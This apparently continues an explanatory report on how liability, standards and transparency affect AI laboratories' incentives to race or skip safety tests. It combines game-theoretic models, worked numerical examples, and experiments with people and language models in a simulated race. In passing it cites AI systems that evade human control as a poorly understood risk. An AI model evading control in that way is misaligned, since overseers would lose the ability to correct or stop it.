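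Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse the same problem in a richer model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper after Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety research.

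Up to a certain level of risk, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm would earn at least as much when both pace as when both race. The firms can sustain it by threatening to race forever once either speeds up. The same threat restrains A at low liability, and it depends on the same condition there.

The threat of a race is a weaker deterrent if the firms can hide new models before deploying them, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival starts racing. At low risk, pacing then fails however briefly models stay hidden. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if that delay is short enough, and at high risk it can last however long the delay is.

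Under the paper's formula, a firm can gain by speeding up in secret if its rival takes long enough to respond. This calculation uses the growth, discount and safety rates from one of the paper's examples and adds a constant disaster risk of 0.75 per unit of time while a firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing together is then worth 0.40 to each firm. Speeding up is worth 0.36 if the rival responds at once and 0.44 if the rival never notices. The gain from secrecy outweighs the loss from the later race once the delay exceeds about 0.27 units of time. These units don't correspond to months or years, so the calculation shows only that a threshold exists and how it arises.

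Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator embedded in the laboratory. In the running example, the value of this disclosure depends on the liability bill. At a bill of 1, both laboratories race if they can't see each other, and neither starts if they can. At a bill of 3, one laboratory races in either case, because B wouldn't want to respond even if it saw A's move. Moderate liability could therefore cancel the benefit of a government's disclosure rules.

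### When the laboratories distrust each other

Low liability prevents a race only if each laboratory expects the other to keep testing. Suppose A thinks B may be about to start, and that responding late would leave A half a unit worse off than racing from the beginning. With no liability, A gets 4 by starting at once. If it waits, it gets 5 if B keeps testing and 3.5 if B starts. A therefore starts if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to start, even though both laboratories would prefer that they both keep testing.

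A bill of 1 raises that figure to 80 percent, because it makes a race worse for A without changing what A earns if both test. Some liability can therefore make the laboratories less likely to race out of distrust. But the loss from responding late also lowers the bill at which B stops matching from 2 to 1.5, so the valley begins at a lower bill.

In *Racing to Ruin*, distrust is more damaging than poor visibility. Two firms advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, they may both stop, but they may also both continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

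Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being an irrational type that never stops. If trust, meaning the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational, is low enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In their numerical example, where a firm takes two units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, this threshold is about 9 percent. Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both possible. Above about 17 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises. These percentages are low because a race in the example usually ends in disaster within two units of time, so even a small chance of stopping it is valuable.

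In the same model, a middling amount of transparency can also keep the firms from stopping. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, the two can stop together when news about the rival takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, on average. They can't when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, but they can again when it is shorter. With faster news, a firm loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, so each waits for the other. With very fast news, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. More transparency can thus encourage the wrong response before it encourages the right one, much as liability does in the running example.

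### Shared disasters and private bills

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers models liability. In their models, a disaster hurts both firms, and neither pays damages. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater risk only ever favours pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account. A middling amount of liability could still make starting a race more likely, because a loss that both firms share affects the rival's response differently from damages that one firm pays alone.

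The last section showed that a shared loss can deter a laboratory from starting a race but not from joining one. In the valley, liability doesn't deter a laboratory from starting a race, but it does deter B from joining, because B owes no damages if it stays out.

When the disaster risk in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is constant, the two effects balance exactly. With the rates used above, once the risk reaches 1 per unit of time, a firm no longer gains from racing against a pacing rival, and racing is no longer its best response to a rival that races. No level of risk removes the threat that the rival will race in response while preserving the gain from moving first, so there is no valley.

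A shared loss can also narrow or eliminate the valley in the running example. If each laboratory loses an expected 1 unit whenever either or both of them race, B still matches at any bill below 2. But A now gains only 3 by racing alone, so the valley runs from 2 to 3. The valley disappears if the shared loss is 2 or more. Developers that seriously fear for their own survival are therefore less likely to face a liability valley than developers that worry mainly about harm to others.

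In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe the shared case for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They calculate how bad a disaster must be for each state to pause if its rival pauses, and how bad it must be for the state to pause even if its rival races. In what they call "Trust", the disaster is bad enough for a state to pause only if its rival does, so a mutual pause is stable as long as each state expects it. The liability thresholds in the running example are in the opposite order. A laboratory needs to face a bill of 4 to test if its rival tests, but only 2 to test if its rival races. Between 2 and 4, it therefore tests if its rival races and races if its rival tests.

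The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, also describes a situation called "Subversion", in which one state pauses while the other races. It looks like the valley but has a different cause. The leading state is far enough ahead to pause, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

More danger doesn't always produce more restraint even when the danger is shared. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk created by a technology continues after both firms stop developing it. Each firm then stops when the percentage gain in profit from another step is no larger than:

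increase in risk ÷ (discount rate + existing risk)

Suppose a step would raise profits by 7 percent and the annual risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, and the firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. They continue only if the percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing annual risk. If the existing risk is 10 percent, that threshold is 0.02/0.20, or 10 percent, and the firms stop. If the existing risk is 30 percent, the threshold is 0.02/0.40, or 5 percent, and they continue. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms that are already likely to lose everything have less reason to avoid further risk.

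### How well established is the valley?

The liability valley is only a theoretical possibility. There appears to be no published model in which the first unsafe move becomes more likely and then less likely as liability rises, and the term "liability valley" does not seem to be used in the research literature. The derivation above is simple and logically sound, but its payoffs are invented, and modest changes to them remove the result.

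The closest published work leaves out at least one element needed to answer this question. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes private liability, but its game ends before the rival can respond to the first deployment. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study safety standards instead of liability, and their players are a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it, not two rivals in a race.

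*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes an evolutionary model in which players see each other's moves and the risk falls only on the player who behaves unsafely, much as liability would. When selection strongly favours higher payoffs, the most successful strategy at low risk is always unsafe. At intermediate risk it begins unsafely and then responds to the rival, and at high risk it begins safely. In this model, a middling amount of liability therefore doesn't make starting a race more likely than a low amount does, because unsafe first moves are already the norm at low risk.

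## What else can make partial liability backfire?

The liability valley depends on how a rival responds to the first unsafe move. Partial liability can also fail or backfire for other reasons, such as a developer's limited assets or its reluctance to find out what its systems can do. Some of these problems lead developers to take less care, while others make starting a race more attractive.

### Developers that cannot pay in full

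A judgment-proof developer's expected bill may be too low to stop it from racing. If Laboratory A has 30 units at stake and its untested model has a 10 percent chance of causing harm, it never expects to pay more than 0.10 × 30 = 3 units, however strict the law. That isn't enough to deter it from starting a race that nobody joins, because it gains 4 units by doing so. Victims could also claim the 9 units it earns by racing alone, but this raises its expected bill only to 3.9 units, which is still less than the gain.

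If Laboratory B also has 30 units at stake, stricter liability can do harm. A higher liability share can raise both bills from 1, where neither laboratory starts a race, to their maximum of 3, which is inside the valley. The same is true of any two laboratories that each have between 20 and 40 units at stake.

Limited assets also reduce care. In Shavell's 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem, a company keeps adding precautions until one more unit of spending saves it only one unit in expected damages. As before, *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Under strict liability, the two levels of care satisfy:

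efficient care: −*p*′(*x*) × *h* = 1

care by a judgment-proof company: −*p*′(*x*) × *y* = 1

Here −*p*′(*x*) is how much one more unit of spending lowers the probability of an accident. If the harm is 60, it is efficient to buy any precaution that lowers the probability by at least 1.7 percentage points per unit spent. A company with assets of 30 buys only precautions that lower it by at least 3.3 points per unit.

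Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when companies have limited assets, because taking care eliminates a company's expected payment instead of only reducing it. In the earlier example, the lone laboratory's tests cost 4 units and leave a 2 percent risk. The laboratory needs 50 units at stake to find them worthwhile under strict liability, and 40 under negligence. With 30 units, it skips them under either rule.

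Shavell's model treats care as something that doesn't use up the assets available to victims. The economist T. Randolph Beard dropped that assumption in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) and found that a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. If an accident would bankrupt the company, any money it had saved on care would go to the victims. The company therefore bears the cost of care only if no accident happens, and it chooses *x* to maximise:

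(1 − *p*(*x*)) × (*y* − *x*)

Suppose a precaution costs 7 units and lowers the probability of a 60-unit harm from 60 to 50 percent. It prevents only 6 units of expected harm, so it isn't worth its cost, and a company with 200 units and full liability doesn't buy it. But a company with 50 units would lose everything if the harm occurred. It expects to keep 0.4 × 50 = 20 units without the precaution and 0.5 × 43 = 21.5 with it, so it buys the precaution.

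The subsidy that Beard identified is small when accidents are unlikely. If tests leave a 2 percent risk, victims in effect pay only 2 percent of the cost of the tests. For a laboratory with 30 units at stake in the running example, this subsidy is much smaller than the shortage of care that Shavell described.

Liability can give a developer a new reason to race. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers a company that has caused a ruinous accident and is awaiting judgment. It may "gamble for resurrection" with a risky project that could earn enough to keep it in business. Suppose Laboratory A has 30 units and will soon owe 60. If it finishes its tests, it earns 5 units and still goes bankrupt. If it rushes out a model instead, it has a one in ten chance of earning 50 units, which would leave it with 20 after paying what it owes. If the gamble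 fails, the laboratory is no worse off, however much the model harms outsiders.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence might make such gambles less tempting. The company might win its case, and further recklessness could turn the jury against it.

The judgment-proof problem thus affects both how much care companies take and whether they start a race, and the direct remedy is to put more money at stake. Shavell found that judgment-proof companies have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium pays for damages they would otherwise escape. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had not hired independent parties to investigate its risks. The directors' wealth would cover little of the damage, but the threat of losing it could discourage them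 from gambling with a failing company.

### Liability that reduces the return on safety

Liability can also lead a company that can pay damages to take less care, because it makes the business less profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates an access fee with each business. The businesses can pay for further safety training before they decide how much to produce.

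In the basic version, only the businesses pay for accidents. In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. More safety training would avoid part of this new liability, but the rest would remain even if the model were perfectly trained. When the fee depends on usage, safety investment rises or falls with this product:

(margin − unavoidable liability) × (avoidable accident cost + avoidable liability)

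All amounts are per unit of output. The margin is the highest price a customer would pay minus the costs that training can't reduce.

Suppose the margin is 50 and the avoidable accident cost is 2, so the product is 100. If the new liability has an avoidable part of 1 and an unavoidable part of 5, the product rises to 45 × 3 = 135, and safety investment rises too. If the unavoidable part is 20, the product falls to 30 × 3 = 90, and investment falls. The two effects balance when the unavoidable part is about 17, a third of the margin, so in this example liability reduces safety investment only if it is heavy and mostly unavoidable.

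Judging by the formula, the negative effect arises because higher costs reduce output, and safety training that saves a fixed amount per unit is worth less to a company that sells fewer units. Tsoy instead attributes the effect to lower profits, which limit the companies' ability to invest, but no company in the model runs short of cash.

The profit effect is a problem mainly because it reduces care. Companies in Tsoy's model don't race to release a product, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. Lower profits might discourage companies from starting a race. If every payoff in the running example shrank by a fifth, the gain from starting one would fall from 4 units to 3.2. Courts could avoid the loss of care by limiting liability to accidents that reasonable precautions would have prevented, as negligence law does in principle. Governments could also subsidise safety training, which would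 raise both investment and profits but cost public money.

A provider may also pass its liability on to businesses by raising its fee. Tsoy finds that if a government moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider without adding any, the provider raises its fee by the same amount, and safety investment and profits don't change. If the liability is new, the higher fee covers only part of it. Under Tsoy's formulas, a provider and a business with equal bargaining power split a new unavoidable cost roughly in half.

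The result for existing liability assumes that the provider can negotiate over the businesses' safety training as well as the fee, and that everyone can pay the damages they owe. If a small business would have gone bankrupt, moving its liability to a wealthy provider has the same effect as adding new liability, because the provider makes payments that nobody would otherwise have made.

### Standards that bind only the downstream firm

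Laufer and colleagues model minimum safety standards, not damages, and show how a standard for one company in a supply chain can make the final product less safe. An upstream developer first brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety, and a downstream specialist can then raise that level while adapting the model for a particular use. The two share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones increasingly expensive.

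The table uses the parameters and standards from two of their examples and assumes that the companies split revenue equally.

| Standard | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

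Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives from the developer, so the developer must contribute if it wants a safer and more valuable product. With a standard of 0.49, the specialist has to reach that level even if the developer does nothing. The specialist still makes a tiny profit when it does all the work, so the developer contributes nothing.

With these numbers, a standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by contributing. If the standard is between 0.375 and 0.50, final safety falls to that level, so a standard just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. A standard above 0.50 can't reduce safety, because it requires more than the companies would achieve on their own. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, with a single measure of safety, there is always a weak standard for the specialist that backfires, as long as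 both companies receive part of the revenue.

The proposed remedy is to set binding standards for both companies. Each would benefit if both contributed more to safety, but neither can trust the other to do so, because each pays the full cost of its own contribution and receives only half of the extra revenue. Suitable standards make an agreement to contribute more enforceable. In the table, they double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits.

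Tsoy also models a minimum standard for downstream firms and finds that it doesn't backfire, attributing the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and market. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split revenue before the developer does its work, so the developer keeps the same share even if it leaves the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates the fee. If it leaves expensive training to its customers, they gain less from the deal and pay a lower fee. Weak standards may therefore be more dangerous where long-term contracts fix the revenue split in advance.

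The model has no rival developers, so it covers how much care firms take, not whether a developer starts an unsafe race. Its closest equivalent in liability law would be a negligence rule that courts applied only to the downstream firm. That firm would have to meet the legal standard to avoid paying damages, and the developer could rely on it to do so.

In the running example, downstream safeguards could still affect whether a laboratory starts a race. Under full liability, each laboratory faces a bill of 6 units, and neither starts. Suppose business customers must now run their own tests, which halve the probability of harm. The bill falls to 3 units, which is inside the valley, so one laboratory starts a race. Expected harm rises from zero to 3 units, even though each model released without laboratory tests is now less dangerous. Requiring the laboratories to finish their own tests as well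 would prevent this.

### One penalty shared by two people

If a government shifts part of one person's penalty to a second person, the first has less to fear. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) studies this problem in contests such as sport, where a coach may encourage an athlete to take drugs. An executive who presses engineers to release an untested model would be in a position like the coach's.

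In one model, two teams compete for shares of a prize. Each team has a contestant, who does the work, and a manager, who receives part of the winnings. Both say whether they want to cheat, and chance decides whose choice the team follows. Cheating makes the contestant's effort more effective, but an audit may catch the team and impose a fine. If the contestant pays the whole fine, the manager has nothing to lose by cheating. Making the manager pay part of it discourages the manager from cheating, but it also reduces the fine the contestant risks.

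Wu and Bayer find that sharing the fine can reduce cheating only if the expected fine, as a fraction of the prize, exceeds:

(*δ* − 1) / (2(*δ* + 1))

Here *δ* is the factor by which cheating multiplies the effectiveness of effort. If cheating doubles it, the threshold is one sixth of the prize. If the contestant also receives two thirds of the team's winnings, sharing a fine of between one ninth and one sixth of the prize never reduces cheating and sometimes increases it.

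Experiments at the University of Adelaide tested this with a prize of 90 and a 25 percent chance of catching a cheat, so the threshold was a fine of 60. In the main experiment, 248 participants played 20 rounds in fixed roles, with fines of either 55 or 65. When the team shared the fine, the contestant paid two thirds.

With a fine of 55, the manager gains 5 by cheating and expects to pay only 4.6, so sharing the fine doesn't deter the manager. But it does cut the contestant's expected fine from 13.8 to 9.2. The contestant gains 11.7 by cheating if the other team is honest and 8.3 if it cheats, so the contestant now comes out ahead by cheating against an honest team. With a fine of 65, the manager expects to pay 5.4 and should stop cheating.

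The researchers later added a fine of 40, at which sharing was predicted to make everyone cheat. The table shows the percentage of decisions to cheat.

| Fine | Who pays | Predicted | Observed | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| 65 | Both | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| 55 | Contestant | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| 55 | Both | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
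| 40 | Contestant | 50% | 58% | 34% | 86% |
| 40 | Both | 100% | 63% | 51% | 74% |

At the high fine, sharing the fine reduced cheating by about 11 percentage points in the second half of the experiment, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Sharing did not produce the predicted increase in cheating at low fines. Contestants cheated more when the fine was shared, as the theory predicts. But managers cheated less even when their share of the fine was too small to make cheating unprofitable, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

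Wu and Bayer conclude that extending liability to managers is not risky even when policymakers don't know whether the fine is above the threshold. This goes somewhat further than their data support. At a fine of 40, cheating was 5 points higher when both paid. The difference was not statistically significant and shrank in later rounds, but the experiment can't rule out a small increase.

The study examines the decision to break the rules, which is closer to deciding to start a race than to choosing how much care to take. But the teams choose at the same time, so the results can't show whether a team started a race or joined one. The penalty is also a fine for cheating that applies whether or not anyone is harmed.

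In the theory, partial liability backfires because it reduces the contestant's fine. A government could avoid this by keeping the contestant's fine at the full 55 and adding a separate fine for the manager. If the manager's fine were just over 20, neither would cheat in the model.

### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the harm their work may cause. This can happen in any industry, but he finds it especially worrying in AI because society relies on the companies to discover the risks. Most of the leading experts work at these companies, and some of the most severe risks, such as systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood. What a company discovers can be used against it in court. If it knew of a serious fault and released the model anyway, Ramakrishnan thinks courts might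 be justified in awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm.

Partial liability can discourage a laboratory from investigating a risk if its findings would help victims prove their case. Suppose Laboratory A could spend 1 unit on an investigation that would let it reduce the probability of a 60-unit harm from 10 to 4 percent. If it doesn't investigate, victims will struggle to prove their case and it will pay for half of the harm on average, so its expected bill is 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 units. If it investigates, its records will help the victims and it will pay for all of any harm that still occurs. Its expected bill is then 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 units, and the investigation brings the total to 3.4. A therefore prefers not to investigate, although the investigation would prevent 3.6 units of expected harm at a cost of 1.

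Partial liability backfires in this example because A's share depends on what it knows. If A had to pay for all the harm regardless of what it knew, staying ignorant would cost it 6 units, and it would investigate. If it paid for half the harm regardless of what it knew, investigating would cost it 2.2 units and staying ignorant would cost it 3, so it would still investigate.

This mechanism directly affects how much care a laboratory takes, because testing is a form of investigation. It can also encourage a laboratory to start a race by skipping its tests, since skipping them avoids creating records that victims could use. Negligence liability partly corrects for this when the tests are standard practice, but it helps less with new kinds of tests that courts don't yet expect.

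Secrecy could also make partial liability backfire. If laboratories hide their test results for fear of lawsuits, they may find it harder to tell whether a rival has stopped testing, and low liability prevents a race only when they can detect this.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that lawsuits also bring information to light, and cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to trigger car recalls. He also points to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. Such claims can hurt a company's reputation, and some studies have found that this is a stronger deterrent than having to pay damages. However, a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and it can't uncover the results of an investigation the company never carried out.

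Liability also rewards developers for finding faults that they can fix, which is part of Weil's case for relying on damages. In the example, if the investigation let A remove the risk, A would pay 1 unit instead of 3, and its records could not harm it. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest when a developer expects to find a risk but not to eliminate it. The poorly understood risks that concern Ramakrishnan may well be of this kind.

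Legislatures could also make developers pay more if they remain ignorant of the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose that harm, or that don't hire independent investigators. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to adopt a precaution a comparable company was using. In the example, A would investigate if remaining ignorant meant paying for more than about 57 percent of the harm.

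Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, particularly for harms so large that they would bankrupt the developer. Extra damages depend on a successful lawsuit and don't deter a company that couldn't pay what it would owe without them. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed. If that duty included the tests in the running example, a laboratory could no longer lawfully start a race by skipping them.

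## What does the evidence from experiments and other industries show?

No experiment or industry study appears to have tested whether a moderate amount of liability makes the first unsafe move more likely. The closest evidence comes from an online race game in which players risked losing their own winnings, and from settings outside AI where penalties for dangerous conduct rose. The game supports one part of the reasoning behind the liability valley, which is that people respond to what a rival has just done. The evidence that they respond to the size of a penalty is more mixed.

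### A race for a prize worth £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants and asked each to run a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

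Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds.

Unsafe choices carried a risk only for a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

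The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and leaves out the first round. Participants chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but participants were not. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results. In simple comparisons, people in this group chose unsafe significantly more often than people in the other two.

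That difference may not be an effect of the level of risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. The simple comparisons also treat the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. When the researchers allowed for both problems in a regression, the level of risk no longer had a significant effect.

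### Matching, falling behind and moving first

The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour much better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had chosen safe. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. Domingos and Han caution that this isn't a clean causal estimate, because the whole history of a race shapes both players' choices.

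This readiness to match matters for the valley, which depends on Laboratory B not matching when liability is moderate. In the running example, B loses only 1 unit by matching at a bill of 3, since it gets 1 instead of 2. Some people might match anyway, out of anger or habit. By the earlier formula for Laboratory A's expected payoff, starting the race at that bill is worthwhile only if the probability of a match is below 20 percent, so a fairly small tendency to retaliate at a loss would remove the incentive to start. The experiment can't show how common such retaliation is, because matching was often profitable there.

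The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third after rounds in which both players had chosen safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. After rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate has the opposite sign, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

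Falling behind also can't explain why a player starts the race in this game. Safe choices all move players the same distance, so a player can be behind only if the rival has already made more unsafe choices. The finding is about who returns to racing after a pause, or who catches up with a rival that raced earlier.

The first-round choice comes closest to a decision to start an unsafe race, because nobody has yet made an unsafe move. In the simplest regression that includes this choice, people who chose unsafe in the first round had odds of choosing unsafe later that were about a third higher. The effect is smaller and only marginally significant once the regression also includes the rival's behaviour and the state of the race.

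Domingos and Han say that many participants made an unsafe opening move, but they don't give the number for each level of risk. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, sorted the same participants into types based on their opening move and later behaviour. They classed 50 percent as aggressive starters and 39 percent as cautious starters, but didn't separate the levels of risk. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could calculate the missing figures.

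Even those figures would be hard to interpret. Both players chose at the same time in the first round, so a person who chose the unsafe option may have wanted to get ahead of a safe rival or may have expected the rival to race too. Only the first motive is a reason to initiate a race, as the term is used here.

### Losing a prize and paying for harm

The payoffs in this game made a liability valley very unlikely, whatever the participants did. The table shows a player's expected earnings over a race of average length, before any setback, if both players stick to one option.

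| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always unsafe | 121.6 | 68 |

A player gains 62.6 units by changing from safe to unsafe, whether the other player is safe or unsafe. If unsafe players had paid a fixed liability bill, an amount that deterred them from matching would therefore also have deterred them from starting, and the valley would have had no width. A valley requires players to gain more from starting than from matching.

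The size of the setback depended on whether the other player raced. A player who races alone has 121.6 units to lose, while one of two racers has only 68. This difference pushes the result further from a valley. Domingos and Han calculate that racing against a player who always stays safe is worthwhile until the maximum risk reaches about 52 percent, while matching a player who always races is worthwhile up to about 92 percent. So at any level of risk where starting a race is worthwhile, matching it is too.

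The setback also differs from liability for harm, which depends on an injury to someone else and normally increases with the size of that injury. In the game, nobody outside the race could be hurt, and a player's loss depended on their own earnings. The setback most resembles a judgment large enough to take everything a successful developer has made.

A player who lost the race faced no setback, however many unsafe choices they had made, whereas a real developer that came second could still owe damages for a dangerous model. This exemption made it attractive to lose on purpose when the risk was high. Against a rival who always races, a player who starts with a safe choice and then races stays half a step behind and can expect 16.6 units with no risk. Racing from the start brings a tie, worth 68 units before any setback. A maximum risk of 90 percent reduces the expected value of that tie to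 6.8 units, which makes losing the better choice, but at 60 percent the tie is still better, at 27.2 units.

This helps to explain the evolutionary model that Domingos and Han built to interpret their results. Players in the model can always be safe, always be unsafe, or open with either and then copy the rival's previous move. The model has no valley, because the most common strategy opens unsafe at low and medium risk (10 and 60 percent) and safe only at high risk (90 percent).

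Always staying safe never becomes the leading strategy, because a player can beat it with one unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move wins the prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

The model predicts much larger changes in behaviour than the experiment produced. According to Pham and colleagues, its main version predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk. Participants still chose unsafe more than half the time at the highest level. To fit the participants' behaviour, Domingos and Han had to make selection much weaker and random changes of strategy more frequent. The model may describe why people become more careful as risk rises, but it predicts poorly how much risk is needed to make them careful.

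### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, then had language models play the game. They tested GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself at the same three levels of maximum risk. In every round, a model received a description of the race so far and chose its move before learning its rival's. A separate program calculated the results, so a model's arithmetic mistakes could affect its choices but not the score.

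Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The next table compares unsafe choices by level of risk for people, the evolutionary model and the five language models with published figures. The human figures leave out the first round.

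| Unsafe choices (%) | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

GPT-5-nano is the only model that made unsafe choices most often at the middle level of risk, but the peak is less than 3 points high and is based on ten races per level. The Gemini models made unsafe choices steadily less often as risk rose. Claude Opus 5 responded more sharply, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent.

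People differed from one another much more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races. A model can also match the average person without reproducing the range of human behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano came within 2 points of the human average, but the rival's previous move, by far the strongest predictor of people's choices, was one of the weakest predictors of the model's.

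The researchers also doubted whether a model's choices show that it understands the game. They gave a detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe but not if Q did. Larger models may do better, but the study doesn't show that they do.

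The instructions given to the language models also had a large effect. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to their unsafe choices. Language models could help find mistakes in the design of a liability experiment, but their choices are weak evidence of how a company's managers would respond.

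### Higher penalties and shifted blame

Speeding fines offer evidence about real-life penalties. Queensland, Australia, raised its speeding fines on 1 July 2022. Most drivers faced only a higher fine, but drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit also faced more demerit points. Their fine rose from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, and their points from one to three. A driver with 12 points in three years can have their licence suspended.

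Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared drivers caught by fixed cameras in the 150 days before the reform with those caught in the 150 days after. Before the reform, 34.8 percent of drivers caught at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit committed another speeding offence within a year. The reform reduced that rate by 4.6 percentage points, or about 13 percent. Among other drivers the estimated reduction was 0.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

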